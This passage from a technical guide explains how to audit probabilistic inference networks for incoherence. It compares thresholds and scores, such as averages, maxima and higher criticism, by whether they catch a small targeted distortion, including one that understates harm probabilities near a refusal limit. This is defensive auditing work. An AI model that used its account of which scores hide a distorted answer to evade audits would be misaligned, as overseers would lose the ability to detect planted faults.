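A reference network avoids part of this problem. The auditor trains it on problems they control, with the same architecture, size and training budget as the audited network. Its scores on coherence checks show how much incoherence ordinary training error produces.

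The reference must copy the whole procedure, not just match the number of parameters. In the hidden-state task, a simpler kind of network with about 2.7 million parameters had an error of 0.409 bits, more than 5,000 times that of the main transformer. A second transformer of about the same size, from the experiment comparing architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the main transformer. Seemingly minor steps can matter too. Reason and colleagues found that refitting TabPFN's data preprocessing at every update changed its incoherence ratio by up to a factor of six, while its accuracy hardly changed.

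An exact Bayesian model is a poor reference for an amortized network because it makes no approximation error. Reason and colleagues note that some earlier coherence tests calibrated their thresholds against a reference Bayesian model. Such tests allow only for noise, so they will eventually reject any amortized network.

If the reference network is trained on the same data as the audited network, it may share any distortion in those data, and the threshold will then allow that distortion. If it is trained on different data, some of the difference between the two networks will come from the data. An auditor can train one reference of each kind and use a planted distortion to check whether either threshold is tight enough to be useful.

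### Reading the threshold from a quantile

A claimed limit on every error gives a threshold directly, through the table of laws. Estimated errors usually come as a range of values, some much larger than others. The auditor can then choose a false-alarm rate and read the threshold from the scores of honest answers:

1. Divide the questions into types by law, topic, length and how rare the event is.
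2. For each type, calculate the score on n query sets from the reference network, using the same wording, rounding and number of repeats as in the audit. The scores then include the noise floor.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th largest as the threshold for that type.

If a new query set comes from the same population as the n calibration sets, an honest network exceeds the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 999 sets and k = 10, this bound is 1%. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration sets of each type.

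Pooling the question types makes the threshold too loose for easy questions and too strict for hard ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration sets are easy, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.01, and 100 are hard, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.10. The ten largest scores all come from hard sets, so the pooled threshold is about 0.09. A distortion that gives an easy question a score of 0.08 would pass, although no undistorted easy question scores above 0.01. Also, 10% of undistorted hard questions would fail instead of the intended 1%.

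Setting the threshold from the audited network's own scores is worse. A threshold at that network's 99th percentile flags 1% of the query sets whether or not anyone has distorted the answers. If a distortion affects 2% of the query sets and gives them the highest scores, the auditor flags only half of them and reports the same 1% rate as for an undistorted network.

The false-alarm rate is also unreliable when the audit data differ from the calibration data, especially if they fall outside the range of the training simulations. Li, Vehtari and colleagues also use a quantile as the cutoff for detecting such data. They summarize each dataset in a few numbers, measure its distance from the center of the training data, and flag it if it is farther away than 95% of the training datasets. They then apply importance weighting to the flagged datasets.

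In a test with a known posterior, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found that the approximation error generally grew as the data departed further from the training model. A coherence threshold should therefore apply only to questions that pass a check for such departures. Passing does not guarantee accuracy, because the network can still approximate the posterior poorly for a dataset near the center of the training data.

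### Tolerant tests for networks that return only samples

When a network returns only samples, the auditor has to estimate its error from those samples as well as allow for some approximation error. Suppose the exact probability is 0.30 and the auditor wants to detect a network that samples the event 36% of the time. If an honest network would match 0.30 exactly, the auditor must tell 0.30 from 0.36. A test with its cutoff halfway between them, two standard errors from each, needs about 1,000 draws. If honest networks can be off by 0.03, the auditor must tell 0.33 from 0.36. This halves the gap, so the test needs about 4,000 draws.

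Tolerance can require far more samples when there are many possible outcomes. In what computer scientists call tolerant testing, a tester draws samples from an unknown distribution over n outcomes and compares it with a reference distribution. It should accept if the distance between the two distributions is at most ε<sub>1</sub> and reject if it is at least ε<sub>2</sub>. When ε<sub>1</sub> = 0, the number of samples needed grows only with √n. If the reference is uniform, for example, the tester can count how often two draws coincide, which happens with probability 1/n under a uniform distribution and more often under any other. Since m draws contain about m²/2 pairs, coincidences start to appear once m is around √n.

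The number of coincidences among draws doesn't determine how far apart two distributions are. For example, a distribution over 10,000 outcomes in which half are 20% too likely and half are 20% too unlikely has a total variation of 0.1 from uniform. A second distribution, in which one outcome has an extra probability of 0.002 and the rest are slightly too low, has a total variation of only 0.002. Two draws coincide with probability 0.000104 in both cases, so a tester that should accept the second distribution and reject the first needs more information than the coincidence count.

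*The Power of Linear Estimators* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) shows how to estimate a distribution's distance to uniform over n outcomes to within ε from about n/(ε² log n) samples. For fixed ε, this is optimal up to a constant factor and only a logarithmic factor below n. Their *Estimating the Unseen* shows that about n/log n samples also suffice to estimate the distance between two unknown distributions.

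Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cases between exact matching and full estimation of the distance. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of samples is

√n/ε<sub>2</sub>² + (n/log n) × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε<sub>1</sub>/ε<sub>2</sub>².

The first term is the cost of an exact-match test and the second is the price of tolerance. For a million outcomes and ε<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, with constant factors set to 1, the formula gives:

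| Tolerance ε<sub>1</sub> | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 172,000 |
| 0.02 | 390,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,910,000 |

Very small tolerances, up to about 0.001 here, require almost no extra samples. A tolerance of half the rejection distance requires about 19 times as many samples as no tolerance. A less accurate network has a larger e, which raises ε<sub>1</sub>, so auditing it takes more samples.

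Canonne and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by dividing each outcome's contribution to the test statistic by a factor that grows with the discrepancy on that outcome. This prevents a single large discrepancy from dominating the result, as one did for the second distribution above. But a targeted distortion of one outcome would look like that distribution too. The tolerant test accepts it by design because the total variation distance is only 0.002, even though the affected outcome is 21 times as likely as it should be.

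Comparing joint distributions sampled in two orders is harder still, because the auditor knows neither distribution. For a million outcomes and ε<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the exact-match part of the formula rises from 100,000 to about 215,000 samples. As in the table of laws, the tolerance should be four times the error in the network's separate answers, so an error of 0.01 gives ε<sub>1</sub> = 0.04.

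Some networks can also draw samples restricted to a chosen range of outcomes. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (2025) gives a tolerant test for this case. The number of samples it needs depends on the shapes of the two distributions instead of directly on n. That number grows with the fourth power of 1/(ε<sub>2</sub> − ε<sub>1</sub>), so halving the gap between the two distances multiplies it by about 16.

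## Which scores catch a small targeted distortion

The thresholds above apply to one query set at a time, but an audit covers hundreds or thousands of sets, so the auditor has to combine their residuals into a few numbers. Auditors usually take an average, which is bad at detecting a targeted distortion. Averaging over 1,000 sets divides the effect of one distorted set by 1,000 but divides the noise by only about 32, the square root of 1,000.

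### A simulated audit

Suppose that noise gives every residual a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that someone has added 0.30 to the residual of one set out of 1,000. The mean absolute residual barely moves:

1. Noise alone makes the absolute residual 0.0160 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0121.
2. The average over 1,000 sets therefore has a standard error of 0.0121/√1000 = 0.00038.
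3. The distorted set contributes about 0.300 instead of 0.016. This raises the average by 0.284/1000 = 0.00028, or 0.75 standard errors.

An honest network would show a rise at least that large in 23% of audits.

The mean square residual gives more weight to large residuals. Noise alone makes it 0.0004, with a standard error of 0.000018. The distorted set adds 0.30²/1000 = 0.00009, which is 5 standard errors. The largest residual gives the clearest signal. Without a distortion, it is typically about 0.07 in an audit of this size and exceeds 0.081 only 5% of the time, but here it is about 0.30.

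Suppose that no set has a large error but every residual is 0.005 too high. The mean of the signed residuals has a standard error of 0.02/√1000 = 0.00063, so this shift moves it by 8 standard errors. The largest residual barely helps, because its chance of exceeding 0.081 rises only from 5% to 8%.

| Score over 1,000 sets | One residual raised by 0.30 | Every residual raised by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
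| Signed mean | 0.5 standard errors | 7.9 standard errors |
| Mean absolute residual | 0.75 standard errors | 1.3 standard errors |
| Mean square residual | 5.0 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |
| Largest residual (limit 0.081) | about 0.30 | about 0.07 |

The mean square does well here because the shift is large. If the shift is 0.10 instead of 0.30, the mean square changes by only 0.6 standard errors, while the largest residual still exceeds 0.081 in more than 80% of audits.

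The median does worse than any of these. One distorted set moves the median absolute residual by 0.03 standard errors, and a shift of 0.90 would move it no further. This explains how Dragonevskiy's median could stay near zero for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while bets between two question formats won more than 0.25 on 13% of the propositions. Dragonevskiy concluded that "the aggregator, not the target, was the problem".

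A signed mean misses errors that cancel out. If half of the 1,000 sets were 0.005 too high and half 0.005 too low, the signed mean would be zero. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a real example from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in a model's average score was 0.0068, but the median of the average size of the change on individual questions was 0.0678, about ten times as large.

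These calculations also assume that the auditor knows the noise level exactly. If the true standard deviation were 0.021 instead of 0.020, the mean square of an undistorted network would rise by 2.3 standard errors, enough to look like a violation. But the limit on the largest residual would only need to rise from 0.081 to 0.085.

Approximation error matters even more for the signed mean. A signed mean 8 standard errors from zero shows that a shared shift of 0.005 is real, but ordinary training error could have caused it, because the shift is far below the 0.042 that the product law allows when every answer may be off by 0.02. Adding the same 0.042 to the limit on the largest residual raises that limit to about 0.12, which is still well below a residual of 0.30.

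### Correcting the maximum for many query sets

With a single query set, an auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would flag a residual above 0.039, or 1.96 standard deviations. The same limit would flag about 50 of 1,000 undistorted sets. The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of sets, which gives each set a rate of 0.00005 and raises the limit to 0.081, or 4.06 standard deviations.

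The limit grows slowly with the size of the audit, from 0.096 for 30,000 sets to 0.109 for a million. A large audit therefore loses little sensitivity to any one set. An average, by contrast, becomes less sensitive to a single distorted set as the number of sets grows.

The correction depends on the far tail of the noise, which few auditors have measured. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation but follows a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. About three honest sets in 1,000 would then exceed 0.081. An auditor can avoid assuming a noise distribution by running a reference network on 19 batches of 1,000 sets and recording the largest residual in each. If the audited network is honest and its noise matches the reference, its largest residual on 1,000 sets has a one in 20 chance of exceeding all 19.

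Every audit has a worst-scoring set, so finding one proves nothing by itself. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which studies how automated safety systems treat different languages, makes this point about the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. A ranking always has a bottom, even if no language is treated unfairly. The problem is greatest when groups are small. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), one metric was the lowest accuracy in any class, and the rarest class had two examples, so changing one answer moved its accuracy by 0.5.

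### Looking for distorted groups

A distortion aimed at a class of questions may shift all of them by an amount too small to stand out in any one. Suppose the 1,000 sets cover 20 topics with 50 sets each, and someone raises every residual in one topic by 0.01. The overall signed mean moves by 0.8 standard errors and the mean square by 0.3. The average for that topic has a standard error of 0.0028, so it moves by 3.5 standard errors. The limit, corrected for testing 20 topics, is 3.0 standard errors, so the auditor detects the shift about 70% of the time.

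Averaging by topic catches the distortion only if the auditor's topics match it. If the 50 affected sets were spread evenly over the 20 topics, no topic average would move by more than about 0.2 standard errors. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example of how an average can hide errors in one group, in which a system for reading scans has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive type of cancer.

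Each group that the auditor compares also needs enough cases of its own. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that, when errors occur 10% of the time, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 per language.

### Averages of the worst sets

Averaging only the worst few scores is a compromise between the average and the maximum. In the simulated audit, the average of the ten largest absolute residuals is about 0.058 for an undistorted network and about 0.083 when one set is distorted. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the overall mean alongside the worst score and the averages of the worst three and worst five, so that the mean does not hide severe failures.

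*SHARP* (2026), a benchmark of social harms in language models, uses the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. It found two models with practically the same mean risk whose averages over the worst 5% differed by about 0.45 on a logarithmic risk scale, so their ranking depended on which summary the evaluator chose.

How many scores to average depends on how widely the fault spreads. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared four ways of combining scores for the steps of an AI agent's run. The mean of the three largest scores beat the maximum significantly on three of 13 datasets, and the maximum was best or tied on only three. Averaging helped on arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer disturbed several steps mildly. The maximum did well on agent tasks, where most of the signal came from a single step at which the agent gave up.

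The researchers had chosen the maximum in advance and kept it after seeing these results, since switching to a summary that improved a bad result would have biased the comparison. For the same reason, an auditor should choose the scores before looking at the residuals. Using several scores loses little sensitivity, since splitting the 5% false-alarm rate evenly among four of them raises the limit on the largest residual only from 0.081 to 0.087.

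### Higher criticism

A distortion can affect too few sets to move an average and shift each one too little to stand out. Higher criticism is a statistic for such cases that tests whether there are more moderately large residuals than chance would produce. John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average (retold in Donoho and Jin, 2004, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*).

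Tukey's statistic compares the two proportions:

HC = √N × (fraction of tests significant at level t − t) / √(t(1 − t)).

For the psychologist this is −0.43, so the results contain no sign of a real effect. Tukey used only the 5% level. Donoho and Jin calculate the statistic at every level up to some limit, usually one half, and take the largest value. In an audit, this takes four steps:

1. Convert each residual to a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a residual at least that large.
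2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the i-th smallest, π<sub>(i)</sub>, calculate √N × (i/N − π<sub>(i)</sub>) / √(π<sub>(i)</sub>(1 − π<sub>(i)</sub>)).
4. Take the maximum and compare it with a critical value from simulations of honest data.

Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, recommend leaving out p-values below 1/N, because the higher criticism statistic behaves erratically there. For 1,000 tests, the critical value at the 5% level is 3.17 without them and 4.77 with them. But if only one of 1,000 sets is distorted, its p-value is far below 1/1000, so it is left out. An auditor who uses the modified statistic should also check the largest residual.

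The theory predicts when higher criticism helps. Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper assumes that n<sup>1−β</sup> of n tests have a shift of √(2r log n) standard deviations, and it asks how large r must be for reliable detection as n grows. For higher criticism the answer is

β − ½ when β is between ½ and ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between ¾ and 1.

No method can do better. For the maximum, the second formula applies over the whole range and gives a larger value than the first when β is below ¾. With a million query sets, the maximum is therefore as good as higher criticism if fewer than about 32 sets are affected, and worse if between 32 and 1,000 are.

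These results describe the limit of very many tests, so the following example uses a realistic audit size. Suppose an auditor checks a million sets for upward shifts only, the noise is again 0.02, and 400 of the sets have residuals that are 0.05 too high. Noise alone would put about 13 sets above 0.084, and the distortion raises the expected number to 31. With a critical value of about 3.35, extrapolated from the 2015 simulations, this count alone makes higher criticism flag the network in at least 84% of audits. The maximum flags it in 62%, the mean square in 55% and the signed mean in 26%.

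Higher criticism loses its advantage in an audit of 1,000 sets. If 20 sets are 0.05 too high, the mean square flags the network in 85% of audits, the maximum in 83% and higher criticism in at least 79%. The maximum and the mean square are therefore enough for small audits. Higher criticism is worth adding when the network needs so little compute that an auditor can run hundreds of thousands of sets.

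Higher criticism also needs accurate p-values and independent tests. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, prove that it remains optimal for many kinds of non-normal noise, but the auditor must still know the noise distribution to calculate the p-values. The tests are not independent if many query sets reuse the same question. If the answer for "rain" is 0.03 too high and 50 sets depend on it, all 50 residuals shift together, and the statistic counts one error as 50 pieces of evidence.

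### Betting losses across unrelated sets

As in the earlier example of unrelated pairs, capping the total stake makes the betting loss a maximum over the sets, while capping each stake makes it a sum. Suppose each of the 1,000 sets consists of an event and its negation. With the total stake capped, the loss is half the largest residual, so the loss is about 0.034 for an undistorted network and 0.15 with the distorted set.

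With each stake capped, the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals. Noise alone gives a sum of 15.96 with a standard deviation of 0.38, and the distorted set adds 0.28. That increase is 0.75 standard errors, the same as for the mean absolute residual.

An auditor can also lose the benefit of the total-stake cap by averaging afterwards. Andrews and Sarkar report a mean loss of 0.0021 over 100 stock-days, with a 95% interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. An extra loss of 0.05 on one stock-day would have raised the mean by 0.0005, leaving it inside the interval. They also report how many stock-days exceeded fixed limits, which would reveal such a case. Dragonevskiy proves a related result for bettors who may combine only a few questions. The most such a bettor could win equals the largest violation in any permitted group, so a maximum over small query sets measures it exactly.

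Market-maker scores add up across unrelated sets because the arbitrageur trades in every market. Near even odds, each score is about the square of the residual, so the sum behaves like the mean square. In the simulated audit, noise alone produces a total of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.018. A distorted set whose answers are 0.50 and 0.80 adds 0.105, or about 6 standard deviations.

If that total were reported as an average, anyone using the 0.01 pass mark would miss it, because the average score is only 0.0005. Paleka and colleagues also report the share of query sets that fail, rounded to whole percentages. In the simulated audit, one set in 1,000 would fail, which rounds to 0%. An audit should give the number of failures and list them.

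### Small probabilities and decision limits

The residuals above were large in probability units, but a targeted distortion that hides a rare harm may be tiny. Suppose a system refuses any request whose probability of serious harm is at least 0.01. For one request, the network's other answers imply a probability of 0.012, but its direct answer is 0.008. The system allows the request because of a residual of 0.004, which is a fifth of the noise in the simulated audit.

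The market-maker score for this pair is 0.0004, the average that noise alone produces at even odds when the standard deviation is 0.02. A tenfold understatement, from 0.010 to 0.001, scores 0.0047, about as much as the largest of 1,000 honest sets at even odds. If an auditor pools rare and common events, neither distortion stands out.

In log-odds, the shift from 0.012 to 0.008 is 0.41 and the tenfold understatement is 2.31. These larger numbers make the distortion easier to detect only if the noise in log-odds is small. In Potash's tests, the noise from rewording was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. With 1,000 sets, the corrected limits for these two models would be 0.65 and 2.6, so a shift of 0.41 would pass for both, and even the tenfold understatement would usually pass for Haiku. If rewording were the only noise, averaging three wordings would catch a shift of 0.41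 more than half the time for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Haiku would need about 40 wordings.

Clipping hides part of the shift before any score is computed. If the auditor raises every answer below 0.01 to 0.01, as Potash did, the shift from 0.012 to 0.008 shrinks from 0.41 to 0.18, and the tenfold understatement disappears. Between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers lay at or beyond the limits of 0.01 and 0.99. Potash found that different limits left the conclusions unchanged, but the test items all had correct answers between 0.1 and 0.9, so this finding is no evidence about rare harms. Rounding answers to two decimals hides the whole shift, because 0.012 and 0.008 both become 0.01.

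Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, offer an alternative to clipping. They evaluate estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For a correct probability q and an estimate p, their loss is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)<sup>α</sup> dt, taken from q to p.

The exponent α sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes errors near zero, and ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0. With α = 0 the loss is half the squared error. When α is above 1.5, the loss penalizes an understatement by a given factor more than an overstatement by the same factor.

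A coherence auditor doesn't know the correct probability but can use the implied one instead. With α = 2, ε = 0.0001 and an implied probability of 0.01, a direct answer of 0.10 scores 1.4, an answer of 0.001 scores 6.0 and an answer of zero scores 95. All three scores are finite, and understating the risk scores worse than overstating it. The choice of α is a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is, and it can change the result. When understatement was penalized much more heavily than overstatement in Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the estimator that did best under roughly symmetric penalties often did worse than one that tended to overestimate.

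*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its forecasts of rare failures with both absolute error, which shows mistakes about large probabilities, and error in log probability, which shows mistakes about small ones. An audit that reports residuals in both units covers both cases.

When the decision limit is known, the action-coherence check lists the sets in which the queried and implied probabilities fall on opposite sides of it. Noise also causes such reversals, so their number matters less than their direction. If noise affects the two probabilities alike, about half of the reversals should make the system more permissive. Among audits with ten reversals, all ten would be permissive by chance about once in 1,000. With only one or two reversals, the auditor can't tell distortion from noise without asking those questions again.

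### The odds of meeting a distorted set

No score can detect a distortion in a query set that the auditor never asks about. If a fraction f of all sets is distorted, an audit of n random sets misses every distorted one with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the auditor needs n ≈ 3/f for a 95% chance of including at least one. If one set in 10,000 is distorted, that is about 30,000 sets. An audit of 1,000 sets has a 9.5% chance, and an audit of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

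These figures assume that the score flags every distorted set in the audit. If it flags only 80% of them, the audit needs about 37,500 sets. Scores that rely on several distorted sets need a larger audit, with about 63,000 sets for a 95% chance of including at least three. Training is unlikely to have removed such a rare fault, since the loss budget in the previous section allowed a nearly certain wrong answer on one question in 10,000.

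With three questions per set, 30,000 sets require 90,000 queries. A network that answers in milliseconds can process them in minutes. Reasoning models cost more to query. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for the same prompts to Grok 4.7, so 90,000 similar prompts would cost about $220 and $4,000, respectively.

Far fewer sets are needed if the tester knows where to look. If all the distorted sets belong to a topic that makes up 1% of the questions, and one set in 100 within that topic is distorted, then 300 random sets from the topic give a 95% chance of including a distorted one. Testing each question only a few times can also miss a distortion. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each safety prompt three times per model and found no failure for 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs. The failures it did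 find were concentrated in few prompts. If a distortion appears in only 10% of the answers to a question, three repeats have a 27% chance of showing it.

Extrapolation can partly replace sampling if rare failures are extreme cases of something common. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model produces a harmful output. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

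The method assumes that the ten highest results belong to the same tail as the worst case in deployment, and a targeted distortion breaks this assumption. If the 1,000 sets in the simulated audit contained no distorted set, the ten largest residuals would all come from noise. Extending their trend to 10,000 sets would predict a largest residual of about 0.08, but the actual largest was 0.30.

### Scores against four patterns

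The table shows whether each score would catch a distortion in an audit of 1,000 sets with a noise standard deviation of 0.02 in probability units. In every column except the second, the distortion affects only one set, which the audit includes. "No" means that the distortion would usually be indistinguishable from noise. The log-odds row assumes unclipped, unrounded answers.

| Score | Rare and large (0.50 to 0.80) | Widespread and small (0.005 in every set) | Near zero (0.010 to 0.001) | Near a decision limit (0.012 to 0.008, limit 0.010) |
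|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean residual | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute residual, or betting loss with each stake capped | No | No | No | No |
| Mean square residual, or total market-maker score | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest residual, or betting loss with the total stake capped | Yes | No | No | No |
| Higher criticism without p-values below 1/N | No | Yes, if it tests for upward shifts | No | No |
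| Largest log-odds residual | Yes | No | If log-odds noise is below about 0.57 | If log-odds noise is below about 0.10 |
| Reversed decisions | Only if the limit lies between the two answers | Only in sets close to the limit | Only if the limit lies between the two answers | Yes, but noise also reverses decisions |

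## Running the audit and reading the result

An audit applies these scores and thresholds in six steps:

1. Write the query sets and their wordings, choose the scores, and fix the rules that will turn pilot measurements into thresholds.
2. Measure the noise on pilot questions that the audit itself will not use.
3. Estimate the approximation error.
4. Plant known distortions in a copy of the network's answers and record how often the audit finds them.
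5. Ask the audit questions and compute the scores.
6. Diagnose every flagged set, then report the result with the thresholds and the power.

The auditor completes the first four steps before seeing any answers that count toward the result. Kato, for example, used a 200-item pilot to choose the settings and sample sizes, then preregistered them before collecting the main data. One of the eight planned tests did not meet the pilot's criterion for continuing, so Kato dropped it before its main run.

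### The thresholds of an invented network

This example uses an invented network, with invented answers and faults. Trained on simulated weeks, the network takes a week of weather readings and gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the next day. The auditor writes 1,000 query sets by hand, 50 on each of 20 topics. Each set tests the product law by asking for the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of both A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network always answers near 0.50 for A and near 0.60 for B given A, so that one limit works for every set.

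The auditor uses the largest absolute residual from the previous section's scores to detect shifts in single sets, and the largest topic average to detect shifts across a topic. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, half of the 5% allowed overall.

In the pilot, residuals have a standard deviation of 0.014 across wordings, so the average of three wordings has a standard deviation of 0.008. For 1,000 sets and a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the corrected limit is 4.2 standard deviations, or 0.034.

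To estimate the approximation error, the auditor asks the network 2,000 questions that have exact answers, and no answer is off by more than 0.010. Under the product law, errors of that size can produce a residual of up to 0.010 × 2.1 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.021, so the limit on the largest residual is 0.034 + 0.021 = 0.055. Larger errors could still occur on up to about 0.15% of questions, so a flagged set may result from one of these rare errors.

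For the topic averages, the auditor runs 39 batches of sets through a reference network. The limit is the largest topic average in any batch, 0.012. An honest network with similar errors has a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding that limit.

### Planting known distortions

The auditor then resamples the pilot answers into a copy with 1,000 sets, picks sets at random with a chosen frequency, and adds a fixed shift to their joint answers. The copy goes through the same rounding, averaging and thresholds as the real audit. Repeating this a few thousand times for each size and frequency gives the power, which the auditor plots as one curve per frequency. For the largest residual, the invented network's power is:

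| Shift in the joint answer | 1 set in 10,000 | 1 set in 1,000 | 1 set in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 23% | 93% |
| 0.06 | 7% | 52% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |

When the shift exceeds about 0.08, the audit flags almost every distorted set it tests, so only testing more sets would raise its power. A shift of 0.02 across one whole topic would almost never produce a residual above 0.055, but it would move the topic average well past 0.012.

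Simulating the whole audit is a safer way to choose its sample size than using a formula. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) examines audits for test questions that leaked into a model's training data. In all nine cases where the calibration was usable, a normal approximation gave only 54% to 86% of the sample size needed. Simulating the actual test gave sample sizes with 78.5% to 92% power.

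Adding a shift to one answer is also the easiest distortion to find. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) planted a more realistic one. Their audit checks for leaked test questions by comparing a model's accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on fresh rewordings. They trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on that wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The audit detects only the difference, so it missed an estimated 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%).

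A distortion that someone trains into an inference network could spread to related answers in the same way. If 76% of a shift in the joint answer carried over to the implied probability, the residual would be 24% of the shift, and the joint answer would have to move by 0.23 before the residual reached the limit of 0.055. An auditor should therefore also plant distortions that spread partly to the other answers in the set or, with access to the weights, train a distortion into a copy of the network.

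### Diagnosing the flagged sets

The invented audit takes 9,000 queries, for 1,000 sets of three questions in three wordings. No topic average exceeds its limit, but five sets exceed 0.055. The auditor asks those five again on another day in three new wordings:

| Flagged set | Residual | Residual when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and wet grass | +0.060 | +0.059 |
| Rain and standing water on the road | +0.071 | +0.066 |
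| Rain and a damp playground | +0.064 | +0.061 |
| Fog and flight delays | +0.058 | +0.034 |
| Storm and a power cut | −0.112 | −0.110 |

The fog set's residual falls back inside the limit. Some drop is normal, because the auditor selected these sets for their extreme residuals. New wordings also help to rule out an irrelevant detail in the original prompt as the cause of a large residual. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, such details could raise the loss tenfold.

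#### Checking the logical relation

The storm set has a persistent residual because the auditor's questions do not match. The conditional question asks about a power cut "by evening" and the joint question about one "by noon", so the product law does not connect them. Kato shows how serious such a mistake is. In a simulation, an audit that left out one of the possible labels reported a violation even though the predictor was calibrated and coherent. Leaving out a doubtful relation is safer than including it, because the omission can only lower the score.

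Wording can also break a relation in ways that are harder to notice. Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because people can read "Is the label not X?" as a leading question. Two of their labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already mean that something is false, so adding "not" makes a double negative. They repeated their comparison without those labels to check that the result held.

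#### Reading the winning bet

In the wet-grass set, the bettor wins by buying rain and the called-off ticket and selling the joint ticket. This bet uses all three answers, so it doesn't single out any of them. The auditor asks two more questions, and the network gives 0.20 to "rain and dry grass" and 0.40 to dry grass given rain. The bettor can now also win by selling "rain and wet grass" and "rain and dry grass" for 0.56 in total and buying rain for 0.50. The payouts cancel, which leaves a sure profit of 0.06.

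Both winning bets involve selling "rain and wet grass" at 0.36. Lowering that answer to 0.30 makes all five answers coherent, while any other repair has to change at least two answers. The joint answer is therefore the most likely error, but we can't prove this from the bets. Kato proves that, for unconditional questions, we can never tell from the answers alone which one is miscalibrated. For any answer, some pattern of outcomes makes it calibrated and leaves all the error in the others.

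Only outside information can settle this. The auditor runs the simulator 10,000 times with the same readings, and rain with wet grass occurs 3,040 times. The probability is therefore about 0.304, with a standard error of 0.005, so the network's 0.36 is wrong. Potash also needed exact answers to locate errors. When the models were incoherent, DeepSeek V4-Pro's largest errors were in its probabilities for the hidden factor, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were in its direct answers.

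#### Looking for a common theme

The three remaining sets all concern wet ground, but any three sets have something in common. If the auditor checks 20 yes-or-no properties, each true of half the sets, three random sets will agree on five of them on average. To account for this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, fix the list of properties before looking at any errors. They shuffle the yes-or-no labels to see how large a difference chance produces, then check each surviving pattern on held-out examples.

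Small audits rarely confirm a theme this way. When Repantis and colleagues planted a pattern that made errors 5 to 15 percentage points more likely in one group, their procedure confirmed it in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm the pattern in 80% of simulations. A standard alternative, which shuffles the errors and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, confirmed the same six patterns in their controlled experiment and gave fewer false reports.

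In the invented audit, wet ground was one of the 20 topics fixed in advance. Three flagged sets would all fall in the same topic by chance about once in 420 audits. The auditor writes 200 new sets on wet ground and 200 on other topics. Thirteen of the wet-ground sets exceed the limit, all with positive residuals, and none of the sets on other topics do. In all 13, the readings show a dry week, which occurred in only 0.2% of the training simulations. After the builders add more dry weeks and retrain, the residuals fall within the limit, so the most likely cause is too little training data on dry weeks.

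Two networks can also make the same kind of error. On the battery item where DeepSeek gave Potash the raw rate, GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. It answered 0.375, although its other answers correctly implied 0.275.

The invented report then reads:

The audit tested the product law on 1,000 query sets, with limits of 0.055 on any residual and 0.012 on any topic average. Five sets exceeded the residual limit. One of them fell within it when the questions were asked again, and another contained mismatched questions. In the other three, all about wet ground, at least one answer is off by about 0.028 or more. In the one set checked by simulation, the joint answer is 0.056 too high. The fault recurred after dry weeks in new sets, and retraining removed it. The audit had a 52% chance of detecting a shift of 0.06 if it affected one set per 1,000, and a 7% chance if it affected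 one per 10,000. It did not test for distortions that shift all three answers but keep them consistent with each other.

### What a violation proves

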